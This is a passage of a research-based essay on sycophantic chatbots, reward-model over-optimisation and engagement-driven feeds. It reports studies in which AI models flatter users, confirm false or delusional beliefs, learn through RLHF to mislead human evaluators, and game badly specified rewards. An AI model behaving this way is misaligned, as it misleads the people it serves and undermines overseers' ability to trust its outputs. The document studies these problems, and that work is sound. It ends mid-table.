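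OpenAI had run three kinds of check that could have caught the problem before launch:

- **Automated tests.** The model did well on tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy.
- **A trial with users.** A small number of people tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers.** Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and didn't flag sycophancy as such.

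OpenAI followed the users' ratings despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on what people like at the moment they read an answer. If a training signal rewards flattery, the resulting model will tend to do well in a trial that measures the same reaction. Only the testers were looking for something else, and they had no figures to support their concern.

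OpenAI also knew about the danger. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune that its statement of how its models should behave has a section against sycophancy. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

OpenAI fixed the fault within days. It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This is the kind of correction that Hobson expected in his comments on Christiano's post.

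The correction was easy because the flattery was crude and OpenAI still had the old version. The flattery also arrived all at once, so users could compare the model with the one they had talked to the week before. If a model became slightly more agreeable with each of a dozen updates, users would have no such contrast to complain about.

OpenAI's remedies include new tests for sycophancy and a promise to block a launch based on expert judgement, even when the user trial looks good. The promise matters more than the tests because it lets a person overrule a proxy measure. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help it catch advice that people come to regret, but it won't reveal false beliefs that they remain happy with.

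### Newer models

There is some evidence that newer models flatter less. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the share of sycophantic answers to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent. The company ran this test itself, soon after the behaviour had embarrassed it.

Naveed and Fain's results for the later GPT-5.4-mini are less encouraging. On a set of questions about research on language technology, the unmodified model agreed with the user's stated view 71.7 per cent of the time, against 54.8 per cent for the objective version. These figures don't contradict OpenAI's, because GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, the tests differ, and a model can become less effusive but still give way when a user insists. The objective version differed from the unmodified one only in its instructions, yet its accuracy under pressure was 22 percentage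 points higher. The model was already able to resist pressure, so its tendency to give way was not simply due to a lack of knowledge.

### How confidence can rise while knowledge stands still

A sycophantic AI can mislead a careful reasoner without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains this with a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. In the original, the experimenter says that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule, and the player has to discover the rule. Many players guess something narrow, such as "even numbers going up by two", but the real rule is any three numbers in increasing order.

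Suppose a player gives the narrow rule a 20 per cent chance of being right and the broad one 80 per cent, which makes the odds 1 to 4. The player asks for another example and gets 8, 10, 12. By Bayes' theorem,

new odds = old odds × P(example | narrow rule) / P(example | broad rule).

Suppose someone picks examples at random from those that fit the real rule, and that one in ten would fit the narrow rule if the broad rule were correct. All of them would fit it if the narrow rule were correct, so when the player sees one that does, they should multiply the odds by ten. That gives 10 to 4, or a 71 per cent chance that the narrow rule is right. After a second such example, the chance is 96 per cent.

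A sycophantic assistant picks examples that fit what the player already thinks, so it would offer 8, 10, 12 whichever rule was correct. The examples therefore contain no information about the rule, and the player should have stayed at 20 per cent. The player did the arithmetic correctly but wrongly assumed that the examples were picked at random.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports a test of this idea on 557 people recruited online. Some got feedback that confirmed their current guess about a rule, some got feedback that could refute it, and some used an ordinary chatbot without special instructions. The ordinary chatbot hindered discovery of the rule and raised confidence about as much as the chatbot instructed to confirm guesses. People who saw examples drawn at random found the rule about five times as often.

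This experiment separates Christiano's pair, feeling certain and knowing more, unusually well, because the puzzle has a known answer and the researchers could measure confidence and knowledge independently. But it was a number puzzle, and the participants had nothing at stake. In *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took research of this kind to mean that essentially anyone who uses a chatbot is at risk, but a puzzle experiment can't establish that. Chatbot users can also consult other sources, such as a pharmacist when they have a question about a medicine.

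Repeated conversations might make the error grow. A United Nations University article describes a mathematical model of a perfectly rational user who proposes a hunch, has it affirmed, becomes more confident and returns with a bolder version. In the model, even this user can end up nearly certain of something false.

### Quarrels and politics

Cheng and colleagues studied a less artificial case, advice about personal conflicts. They first put thousands of questions to eleven models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of these, 2,000 came from an internet forum whose community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The models sided with that person 51 per cent of the time on average. They also endorsed the user's conduct in 47 per cent of their verdicts on statements describing harmful acts, some involving deception or forgery.

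The headline figure, that AI affirms users' actions "49% more often" than humans do, is easy to misread. For general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models' average seems to have been 48 percentage points higher, more than double the human rate. These rates exclude answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly criticised the action. The typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 general questions.

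Three experiments then tested how such answers affect people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where the forum had judged them to be wrong, and read either an affirming or a disapproving reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated on a seven-point scale how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

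| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, affirming v. disapproving AI | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62% higher) | −1.45 points (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply credited to a human or an AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43% higher) | −1.03 points (21% lower) |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25% higher) | −0.49 points (10% lower) |

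Their 2025 preprint contained only the first and last of these experiments, so the second is a useful replication. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received affirmation.

Participants still preferred the affirming AI. They rated its answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, and in two of the experiments they were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a human, but this didn't reduce its effect on their judgement, so labelling AI advice probably wouldn't protect them.

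These effects are large for one short exchange. But every participant met either affirmation or disapproval, with no neutral condition, so the gap combines the effects of both and doesn't show how much worse off people were than if they had asked nobody. In the live chats, no one had established who was actually in the wrong, and some of the people who felt more justified may have been right. Still, Cheng and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, so the two groups should on average have been equally at fault, and the live experiment does show that people's conviction depended heavily on which chatbot they got.

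Research on political conversations shows a similar pattern. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people and models from several companies. The 1,083 participants in the first experiment talked about gun control with an unmodified chatbot, one told to validate them or one told to question them, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

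Brief conversations with the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning chatbots had the opposite effect. The validating chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased, so asking users whether a model is biased would be a very bad way to find out.

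The third experiment tested one-sided facts and validation separately. One-sided facts made people more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. This suggests that a developer who removed the flattery might fix only the more noticeable part of the problem. A chatbot that didn't flatter users but kept supplying true facts in favour of their opinions would still make them overconfident, for the reason the number puzzle illustrates, and they would have less reason to suspect it.

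### Persuasion with and without the truth

AI's effect on knowledge also depends on whether making it more persuasive makes it less truthful. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They had 19 language models argue with nearly 77,000 people about 707 political issues, then checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. Further training for persuasion increased the models' effect on opinions by up to 51 per cent, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27 per cent. These methods worked mainly by getting the models to include more information in their arguments. Where they made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate.

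This is close to a direct demonstration of over-optimisation. The researchers optimised for an easily measured quantity, the change in people's stated opinions, and accuracy fell. This may be because a model made to produce more and more facts runs out of well-established ones.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), in which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed in and their reasons for believing it. A chatbot then answered those reasons in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and found 99.2 per cent of them true and none false. The conversations did not reduce belief in conspiracies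 that had really happened.

That last result suggests that persuasion through evidence favours the truth, because true claims tend to have better evidence. This is a serious objection to the idea that more persuasive AI must leave people worse informed. Both sets of findings could be true if a model's arguments are accurate when they draw on information it already has, but become less accurate once someone trains it to win. The topics and methods of checking accuracy differed too much to settle the matter.

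Costello and colleagues also did the hard part themselves when they decided to aim the chatbot at conspiracy theories, and other operators will have other aims. The researchers designed the conversation too, whereas most people choose their own chatbot. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently chose the sycophantic one when they had the choice. AI can evidently help people correct their mistakes, but a company that competes for users has little reason to make that the default.

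### Evidence from ordinary conversations

Experiments can't show how often these things happen outside the laboratory. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. They searched for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

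A small model first removed conversations irrelevant to these risks, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. For false beliefs, failing to correct a wrong statistic counted as mild, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counted as severe. No researcher read the conversations, but the software summarized similar cases. In some of these cases, Claude had told users over dozens of messages that ordinary events proved a conspiracy against them.

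Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind occurred in around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs.

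Figures this small are sensitive to error. In a check against human ratings, more than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but one level can be the difference between moderate and severe. If the model had wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 3,000 as severe, about 500 of the roughly 1,140 severe cases would be false. The count may also be too low, because the first filter dropped about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

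Claude encouraged false beliefs most often by flattering users and rarely by making things up. Users mostly took the lead, asking for confirmation and building on it when they received it. In most groups of these conversations, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. This resembles the spiral in the mathematical model, though these users may have been far from perfectly rational.

In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Users who had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a partner a message that Claude had written, gave a lower share of thumbs-up than average. Part of this contrast comes from the method, because the signs of a new false belief included thanking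 Claude, and the signs of a misjudged action included regret. But it still shows a weakness of approval as a training signal, because users can complain about a mistake only if they notice it, as they would if a message ended their relationship.

Training on approval doesn't necessarily reproduce this bias. The same researchers took a reward model, which is trained to predict human ratings, that Anthropic had trained to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones. They wrote 360 prompts to tempt Claude into bad behaviour, generated 32 answers to each, and let the reward model choose among them. Giving it more answers to choose from barely changed how often it chose harmful ones. Developers can apparently keep the problem from getting worse by training reward models this way, but a signal that neither rewards nor penalises the fault won't remove it.

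### From one conversation to a whole society

Most of the experiments measured people minutes after a single conversation. Many participants were Americans recruited through online panels, and they reported what they intended to do rather than what they later did. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran the longest relevant experiment on sycophancy, which lasted three weeks. It is one of five studies, with 3,075 participants in all, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They found that sycophantic AI gave people immediate emotional support but changed how they approached their closest relationships. If people come to find friends tiring by comparison, they may lose some of the critics who could have corrected them, but three weeks is too short to know whether that happens.

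Sharma and colleagues cover a longer period, from late 2024 to late 2025. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk increased over that time, most sharply around June 2025. Changes in what people asked about can't explain all of the increase, because the share also rose within the riskiest subjects. But the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to talk about their troubles. Also, as models make fewer plain errors, fewer people will leave ratings because of them, so risky conversations will make up a larger share of those rated even if nothing else changes.

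None of the studies measures the net effect on what a population knows. The same person may get flattery from a chatbot about a quarrel and an accurate explanation of a medical test. People also flattered each other before chatbots, and newspapers selected facts to suit their readers. To find a decline in public understanding, researchers would have to test the knowledge and confidence of the same people over years, and compare heavy users of AI with similar people who rarely use it. That comparison will become harder as the second group shrinks.

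Sharma and colleagues suggest one way individual errors could add up to a loss of human influence. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will compete with people who use AI assistants. If assisted workers win because they are faster, and if their assistants' judgements have partly replaced their own, more and more economic and cultural work will express values that nobody quite holds. Thumbs-up ratings can't test this hypothesis, but researchers could study both of its conditions. They could compare the decisions people make with and without an assistant, and ask those people a year later which decisions they still endorse.

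## Reward scores and the quality of AI answers

In the early 1950s, a doctor told the mathematician George Dantzig to lose weight, and Dantzig let a computer plan his meals. He had invented a fast method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, and *The Diet Problem* (1990) is his account of using it on himself. The computer had data on more than 500 foods and a limit of 1,500 calories a day. Dantzig wanted to feel full, which he couldn't measure, so he told it to maximise the weight of the food, excluding water.

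The first menu was odd but edible, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar, which Dantzig's data source listed as containing no water. He removed vinegar, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. His doctor explained that the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three, and the next menu included two pounds of bran. When he capped the bran, the menu included two pounds of molasses. His wife, Anne, then took over, kept some good ideas from the menus, and put him on her own diet, on which he lost 22 pounds.

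This story was the main example behind the 2019 objection that people drop a new method where its answers are absurd. The reply that early programs only gave advice doesn't set them apart from chatbots, whose answers are also advice. The more important difference is that Dantzig could tell the answer was bad by tasting the brine, while someone who asks a chatbot about tax law may have no comparable way to tell.

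### When an incomplete goal does harm

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study when it is harmful to leave something out of a goal, as Dantzig left out salt. In their model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited. The person gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of them. The machine then changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as far as possible.

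If this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the machine could still reduce it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

Suppose a newsroom has 100 hours of staff time a week. It spends a hours writing stories and b hours checking them, and starts with 25 hours on each, which leaves 50 hours idle. The true value of its work is √a + 2√b, but its manager counts only stories, so the proxy is √a. The manager uses the idle hours first.

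| Stage | Writing (a) | Checking (b) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 | 25 | 5 | 15 |
| No idle hours left | 75 | 25 | 8.66 | 18.66 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The proxy rises throughout, but true value rises only until the idle hours run out, then falls as the manager moves people from checking to writing. Once fewer than about seven hours go to checking, the newsroom is doing worse than at the start. Its best plan would have been 20 hours of writing and 80 of checking, with a true value of 22.36, but the proxy gave the manager no reason to choose it.

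The loss in this example has a limit, because checking can't fall below zero hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns unlimited losses. It requires a condition called compactness, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction would either need more resources than are available or produce an undesirable result. If this condition holds and some attribute that the proxy leaves out can fall far enough, maximising any fixed proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and the conference's summary of the reviews, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), mentions a concern about whether the results apply to real-world settings.

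The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the neglected attribute may not be able to fall far enough to do harm. In one of his examples, happiness x and beauty y are equally valuable, neither can go below zero, and 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. A machine that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Compactness holds wherever the world started, but the world loses value if it started with 3 units of each and gains a little if it started with 2 of each.

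The condition is too strong because it rules out any true value that has a floor. There may be a limit to how bad things can get, and maximising a proxy could still do a lot of damage before reaching it. Neth proposes two conditions instead:

- Minimal Balance holds if, whenever true value is as high as it can be, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't produce the best outcome.
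- Actual Balance holds if some unmentioned feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than when they started.

The newsroom meets both conditions. But if writing mattered more than checking, so that the true value was 2√a + √b, counting stories would raise that value from 15 to 20 but keep it below the best possible 22.36. Minimal Balance would still hold, but Actual Balance would not.

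Clarke thought Christiano's argument most likely meant that people will live well but lose most of their potential. On that reading, the argument needs only something like Minimal Balance. If it instead means that people will end up worse off than they are now, it requires Actual Balance, and whether that holds depends on how much the unmeasured things matter. Neth also notes that his results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm would begin.

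### How developers train a reward model

Developers of chatbots want good answers, but asking people to judge every answer would be slow and expensive. A reward model lets them get more out of a limited number of human judgements. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and train a model to give each answer a score that predicts them. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer i to answer j is

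P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)),

where r_i and r_j are the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of being preferred. A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of two points 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

Once trained, the reward model can score millions of answers without further human ratings. Developers can use it for best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. They can also use its scores for reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself. Both methods optimise for a prediction of what people would choose.

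Researchers measure how far this has moved the chatbot from its original behaviour using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if every answer is as likely as before, and it grows as the chatbot favours answers it would once rarely have given. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly with n. It is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

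### How far a reward score can be trusted

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic experiment on over-optimising a reward model. Finding the point where the score stops matching human judgement would have required a huge number of new human ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used the gold model to choose the better answer in 100,000 pairs and trained smaller proxy reward models on those choices. They then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 family against each proxy and checked how the gold score changed.

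At first both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and began to fall, while the proxy score continued to climb. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score R, measured relative to the original model, followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly they run out. Gao and colleagues proposed this formula after looking at values of n up to 1,000. It then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a curve fitted after the fact.

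The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.1, the peak is at d = 5, where R is 2.5. At d = 10 the gains are gone, and beyond that the answers are worse than the original model's. Reaching d = 5 with best-of-n sampling would require choosing from about 200 billion answers, so these numbers only illustrate the shape of the curve. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further and gave a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

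Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. This result goes against the idea that over-optimisation gets worse as AI systems become more capable. However, Gao and colleagues tested only those two sizes, and both models were far weaker than today's.

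They explained the curve using four kinds of Goodhart effect that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished in 2018:

- The regressional effect occurs when a score combines quality with random noise, so choosing the highest scores partly means choosing lucky errors.
- The extremal effect occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones. Longer answers may be better up to a point, for example, but a reward model may go on favouring length beyond it.
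- The causal effect occurs when the score and the quality are correlated, but raising one does nothing for the other. Informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- The adversarial effect occurs when the system deliberately manipulates its score.

Random noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the score is the sum of quality and noise, which are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Answers that score two points above the mean will then average one point above the mean in quality, so quality still improves, though by less than the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the extremal effect, because optimisation leads to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. They thought their models were too weak for the adversarial effect, and warned that their curves might not hold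 for models capable of it.

### When the human judges are wrong

Unlike people, the gold model in this experiment can't be wrong, because its scores define what counts as a good answer. Gao and colleagues mention a 2017 experiment, which Christiano worked on, where a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Even a reward model that predicted the viewers' judgements perfectly would have rewarded this behaviour.

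Training a language model with an imperfect reward can also make its wrong answers more convincing. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models this way and then asked people to judge the models' computer programs and answers to questions. People approved of more of the work after the training, but it was not correct more often.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained a model using the true answers as its reward and had people evaluate it on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness increased, but human approval increased only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, the reward depended only on the final answer and did nothing to improve the explanations, which were generally unconvincing. Evaluators often said they were unsure. In the programming task, evaluators became more confident and better at telling when their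 confidence was justified. A developer who compared the two question-answering models by approval could easily have chosen the less accurate one.

This is a more serious problem for Christiano's critics than the downturn in Gao and colleagues' curve. A developer can find out whether a reward model has stopped tracking human approval by asking more people, but if approval itself has stopped tracking correctness, their ratings will be misleading in the same way. Wen and colleagues found the gap because they knew the right answers, but developers don't know the right answers to many of the questions people ask.

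### Newer results

Later research has looked at how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the largest achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the maximum KL divergence the developer allows. If K is much smaller than log M, the developer is wasting some of the feedback. If it is much larger, further optimisation can't achieve more and risks making the answers worse.

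Because of the logarithm, extra feedback brings rapidly diminishing returns. Under the formula, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit on improvement by only about 40 per cent, provided K is large enough. Similarly, the tallest of 10,000 people will usually be only about 50 per cent further above average height than the tallest of 100.

Aouad and colleagues tested this across the same range of comparisons, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. The formula fitted well, and much better than one in which improvement grows in proportion to M or the square root of M. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted about as well as the square root of log M, so the diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula.

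They also added random noise that reversed about a third of the gold model's choices, and the pattern persisted. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons, but the mistakes in Wen and colleagues' experiment would not, because they all favoured answers that seemed convincing. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested their formula on human choices.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for a means to a goal can stop a system from pursuing the goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gets 100 points each time it achieves its goal, which takes 50 hours, and 5 points for every hour it holds money it could spend on the goal. Pursuing the goal earns only 2 points an hour, so the system scores higher by keeping the money than by spending it on the goal. This resembles Christiano's contrast between wealth on paper and effective control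 over resources.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the term reward hacking for undesirable results that arise when a system optimises a badly specified objective. It acknowledges that most examples in earlier research are harmless and that changing the objective usually fixes them. A score may be wrong even when a computer calculates it. For example, flawed coding benchmarks can reject correct programs.

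Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective based on outcomes will cause a catastrophe. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. An agent that acts at random is unlikely to do much damage, because it would struggle to get a single change accepted, but a superintelligent agent could find extreme strategies that score well and that nobody thought to rule out. To make such an objective safe, its designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want, and a person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit.

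The theorem assumes a system that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed objective, and no current system is like that. Marklund and colleagues also find that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount makes the outcome valuable as well as safe. Similarly, with reward models, a moderate amount of optimisation improved the answers and too much made them worse. But the catastrophe they describe comes from one extremely capable system, so their theorem gives little direct support to the claim that humans could gradually lose control to many ordinary ones.

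### Which remedies work

The simplest remedy is to stop optimizing early. This would have worked in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where the gold score shows where the peak is, but real developers have no gold score. They can ask people to rate samples of answers at intervals and stop when the ratings begin to fall, but this finds the peak in human approval, which may come after accuracy has stopped improving.

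Another remedy is to subtract points as the chatbot moves away from its original behaviour. Gao and colleagues tested such a penalty and found that it worked much like stopping early. At any given distance from the original model, the penalty left the gold score about the same but raised the proxy score, which widened the gap between them. The researchers caution that the result may depend heavily on their training settings.

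A developer who limits drift still has to decide how large the limit should be. Aouad and colleagues propose letting the limit grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. For best-of-n sampling, this roughly means that a developer with ten times as many comparisons can choose from ten times as many answers. The reassuring test of Anthropic's reward model in the last section used at most 32 answers per prompt, or d ≈ 1.6, which is only half the distance that Gao and colleagues reached with 60,000 answers.

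Fresh feedback addresses the cause of the downturn more directly. The developer optimises for a while, asks people to compare the chatbot's new answers, trains a new reward model on their choices, and continues. The new reward model is therefore trained on the kind of answer that the old one overrated. Gao and colleagues estimate that for reinforcement learning, dividing the same total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd log k, so four rounds instead of one would add about 1.4βd. They calculated this from their curve, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round, and did not test it. Fresh feedback does not reduce the regressional effect.

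Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion in their model. If people regularly replace the proxy with one based on whatever matters most at that point, each round can improve true value. This requires a machine that doesn't waste resources, lets people change its goal, and doesn't change the world faster than they can react. Christiano doubts that people could keep up. Neth makes the more basic objection that to know what matters most at each point, people would have to measure all the attributes and their effect on true value, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy.

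Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a machine that leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged. In the newsroom, the machine would use the idle hours for writing without taking any from checking, and true value would stop at 18.66 instead of falling to 10. But it is hard to get a machine to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down.

Developers can also use several reward models at once, or lower the scores of answers that a reward model is uncertain about. According to Aouad and colleagues, these methods can reduce over-optimisation. They work best when the models make different mistakes. If the same persuasive answers misled the people who supplied all the training data, the models will probably make the same mistakes.

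Neth prefers a less demanding remedy, in which people use the best proxy they can find, stop when things are getting worse, and then look for a better one. They only need to notice whether true value is rising or falling, not measure it. The Dantzigs did this over a few evenings, and OpenAI did it with GPT-4o within days. But in Wen and colleagues' experiment, people approved of more answers after training even though the answers were no more accurate, so anyone who judged progress by approval would have seen no reason to stop.

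## Engagement ranking and changes in what people want

A reward model predicts what people would choose, and the experiments on over-optimisation treat people's tastes as fixed. A social media feed also predicts choices, but people use it daily for years, and what they see this year may affect what they want to see next year. A platform can therefore increase engagement by serving people's existing interests better, or by giving them new interests that are easier to serve. The second method may erode people's values themselves, even if they keep all their influence over events.

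### How a feed scores a post

For each post that a user could see, a model estimates the probability of several actions, such as a like, a reply or a long look. The platform then adds up the estimates, using weights that it has chosen:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p is the predicted probability of an action and w is how much the platform values that action. The platform puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten types of engagement, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

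Facebook's experience shows how much the weights matter. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". He presented this as a fix for a bad proxy. The company had concluded from research that talking to friends online was good for people and passive scrolling was not, and he said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 suggest another motive, since staff had worried that users were commenting and posting less.

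The Wall Street Journal reported from those documents that a like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment thirty. Facebook adjusted the points for how closely the people involved were connected. Leaving that adjustment out, here is how two posts would compare, with invented probabilities:

| Post | Like (1 point) | Reaction (5 points) | Significant comment (30 points) | Score |
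|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.60 |
| Attack on a politician | 5% | 6% | 3% | 1.25 |

The photo would win easily on likes alone, but the attack scores twice as high because people argue underneath it.

Facebook's researchers later warned that the new system was having unhealthy effects on politics and news, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. One political party in Poland told the company that, by its own estimate, the change had moved its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. The leaked documents are only a selection, but this case shows that a ranking formula can affect what people write as well as what they read. The party's staff presumably wanted votes as much as before, so their values need not have changed.

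Facebook did make some fixes. The Journal reported that Zuckerberg resisted extending one of them beyond political and health content if it would noticeably reduce the interactions the company was counting. However, according to The Washington Post, Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in 2020, and users then saw less misinformation and were just as active. Facebook took about three years to make that change.

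### Russell's claim about predictable users

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a system that maximises clicks does best by changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict, rather than just finding items they already like. He thought people with extreme political views were more predictable, so such a system would tend to make people more extreme. In the 2019 exchange about whether Christiano's process had begun, one commenter offered this argument as evidence that it had.

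In a made-up example, a user sees 100 posts a day and clicks on 20 per cent of gardening posts but only 10 per cent of partisan ones. Ten days of only partisan posts would raise the user's click rate on them to 30 per cent. Compared with showing only gardening posts, this loses 10 clicks a day for ten days and then gains 10 a day, so it breaks even on day 20. A system that counts only today's clicks will show gardening posts, while one that counts a year's clicks will do better by showing partisan ones.

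To learn this strategy, a system needs a reward that covers many future visits. It also needs some way to learn how today's posts affect next month's clicks, either from a model of how preferences change or by trial and error on a large number of users. In 2023, Twitter's model predicted reactions to a single tweet, so its training didn't directly reward changing what users wanted.

That is only partly reassuring, because companies also test different versions of an algorithm on different users and favour the versions that keep people coming back. A long enough trial could favour a version that happens to make users keener to return, even if the software never predicts anything beyond the next click. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, also note that platforms increasingly use reinforcement learning to optimise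 long-term engagement, with notable work at YouTube and Meta.

Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, tested the idea on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. These users started with similar preferences and gradually moved towards ones they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with certain preferences chose more consistently, which made them easier to engage. One recommender maximised engagement at the current step, and another maximised it over all ten steps. A third also maximised it over all ten steps, but with a penalty for moving users away from their initial preferences and from the preferences they would have developed with a random feed.

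| Recommender | Engagement by users' preferences at the time | Same choices judged by initial preferences | Same choices judged by preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
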